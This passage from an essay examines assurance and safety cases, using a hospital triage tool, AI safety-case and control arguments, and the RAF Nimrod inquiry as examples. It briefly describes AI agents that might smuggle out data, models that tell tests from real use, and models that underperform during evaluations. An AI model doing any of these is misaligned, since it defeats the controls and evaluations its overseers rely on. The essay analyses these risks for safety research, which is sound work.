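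The case also makes it easier to see that some sub-claims depend on each other. A supplier might answer the doubt about language by pointing out that nurses can overrule the tool. But the tool ranks these patients too low because the nurses learned too little about them, so the same nurses are unlikely to notice the error. A checklist with seven separate boxes has no place to record this dependence.

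As it stands, the case doesn't support the top claim, and the hospital shouldn't switch the tool on yet. Even if the hospital answered all five defeaters, it would still need to believe that the five sub-claims are enough. This is the completeness premise, limited to one department and one use. The hospital is more likely to be right about completeness here than for AI in general, but it could still be wrong. For example, its case doesn't yet address non-emergency patients, who may wait longer.

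Raza and colleagues also want evaluators to examine the quality of their own evidence. In their framework, a benchmark result doesn't count if too many of the questions were in the model's training data. A hospital could use the framework's profile of eight scores as evidence in an assurance case, but it would still need to argue why those scores make the tool acceptable in its emergency department.

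### Arguments about ethics and advanced AI

Safety engineers developed this method for plants and vehicles, and researchers have since extended it to ethics. In 2023 Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published a pattern for an ethics assurance argument, in which the top claim is that using a system for a given purpose is ethically acceptable. The system's developers support this claim by arguing that the system brings benefits, that the remaining risks are tolerable and that it doesn't unduly limit people's autonomy. They must also argue that the benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed among the people affected.

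This last step suits the triage tool. The hospital saves nurses' time and most patients wait in a better order, but patients who speak little of the local language face extra risk. Someone using a checklist with one item for benefits and one for safety could miss this, because both may look good overall. The pattern requires someone to write down who gains and who loses, though it can't ensure that their view of fairness is correct.

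In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Developers may argue that it isn't capable of causing one, that their controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Only the argument about good behaviour depends on the system being trustworthy, and it is probably the hardest to support while models can tell tests from real use.

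In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Clymer and three colleagues made an argument from control for an AI agent that a company uses internally and that might try to smuggle out data. A "red team" tests the controls, rather than the agent's intentions, by building versions of the agent that try to steal data in a copy of the real setting. The company can use the results only if three claims hold: the red team got the model to perform as well as it can, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the copy, and the company estimated the real risk cautiously from the test.

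An outsider can challenge each claim separately and, on finding a weakness, can tell which conclusion it undermines. She might ask how long the red team worked, or what the agent can access in the real setting that it couldn't in the test copy. The claims are still hard to establish, particularly if the model performs below its ability during tests.

### The Nimrod safety case

The strongest evidence against relying on such arguments is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government, named the people responsible for the safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

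Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the main reason was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a matter of paperwork and ticking boxes.

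The document may have been worse than having no document at all. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, it gave people a false sense of security and took resources away from keeping the aircraft safe. Consultants charged more than £3 million for one version.

The 30 years of flying were real evidence, but engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, partly so that it could refuel in the air. The record of the earlier aircraft was little evidence of the dangers those changes had introduced. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* adds that earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Defeaters were available, but the writers were so sure of the top claim that they didn't look for them.

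One bad safety case doesn't show that most are bad, and Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish them. The review recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having people who knew the equipment write them. Speaking to the nuclear industry eight years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. The comparison is plausible, but a regulator can't require a good attitude, and a hospital can't tell from the finished document whether the writers had one.

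### When the argument itself becomes a requirement

Bisconti and Galisai propose including assurance cases in the European standards for AI, with a common template and vocabulary so that assessors can follow and challenge the cases.

But once a standard requires an assurance case, producing one is itself compliance. Following the template becomes a criterion, and an assessor checks that the document has all its parts. The hospital would then need some reason to think that a system with an approved case is trustworthy, and would again be relying on the argument from compliance. Requiring a second document to show that the first is sound would raise the same problem.

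Proofs face a version of this regress too, since somebody has to check the checker, but it does little harm because a proof checker is small and checking a proof is easy for a computer. The seL4 team tells anyone worried about the proof to look at its assumptions instead. By contrast, no program can reliably detect bad reasoning in an assurance case, and a language model can write a fluent case for the triage tool in minutes.

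Defenders of assurance cases usually reply that outsiders should challenge the case, and that its writers should record their doubts and revise it while the system is in use. The Nimrod aircraft is a hard test of this reply because its safety case had some outside challenge, some recorded doubts and some revision.

QinetiQ's involvement as an independent adviser didn't prevent the failure, so formal independence isn't enough. A reviewer needs time, access and a reason to find flaws, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who appoints and pays her. The hospital could pay her a bonus for each serious defeater that the supplier missed. It could also leave a known gap in the draft, such as the missing comparison by language, to see whether she finds it.

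The Nimrod's safety case also recorded doubts. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some hazards in both groups, yet the project went ahead as though the work were complete. Recording a doubt helps only if a decision depends on it. A hospital could require that the tool stay off until somebody has answered each defeater or a named director has accepted the risk in writing. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that suppliers publish a list of the functions they haven't tested, with a schedule for testing them. This would at least let buyers see how many functions haven't been tested.

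Bisconti and Galisai want providers to update the assurance case whenever they retrain a model, change where its data comes from or find that conditions have shifted. They also want a rule, set in advance, for when a change requires a new evaluation. This is the most useful of the replies, because such a rule is hard to dismiss later. With the Nimrod, people grew more confident with each year without an accident, and nobody had specified what would lower that confidence.

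Suppose the hospital sees 100 emergencies a month, follows up every patient the tool ranked as not urgent, and agrees to switch the tool off if it misses six or more emergencies in a month. If the true miss rate is 2%, the tool will miss six or more in about 1.5% of months. If the blank pulse field raises the rate to 8%, there is about an 82% chance that the hospital will switch the tool off in the first month. Improving the document's wording does not change these probabilities, provided the hospital counts the misses itself and follows the rule.

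None of this ends the regress completely. A regulator could require paid challengers, lists of open doubts and rules for switching systems off, and suppliers would learn to provide weak versions of all three. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats an approved case as proof that a system deserves trust, but it is less of a problem for someone who reads the case. Lord Cullen, who led several British inquiries into major accidents, said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The nurse who reads the five sub-claims may know that half her colleagues have never been shown the override button, and she can say so before the hospital switches the tool on.
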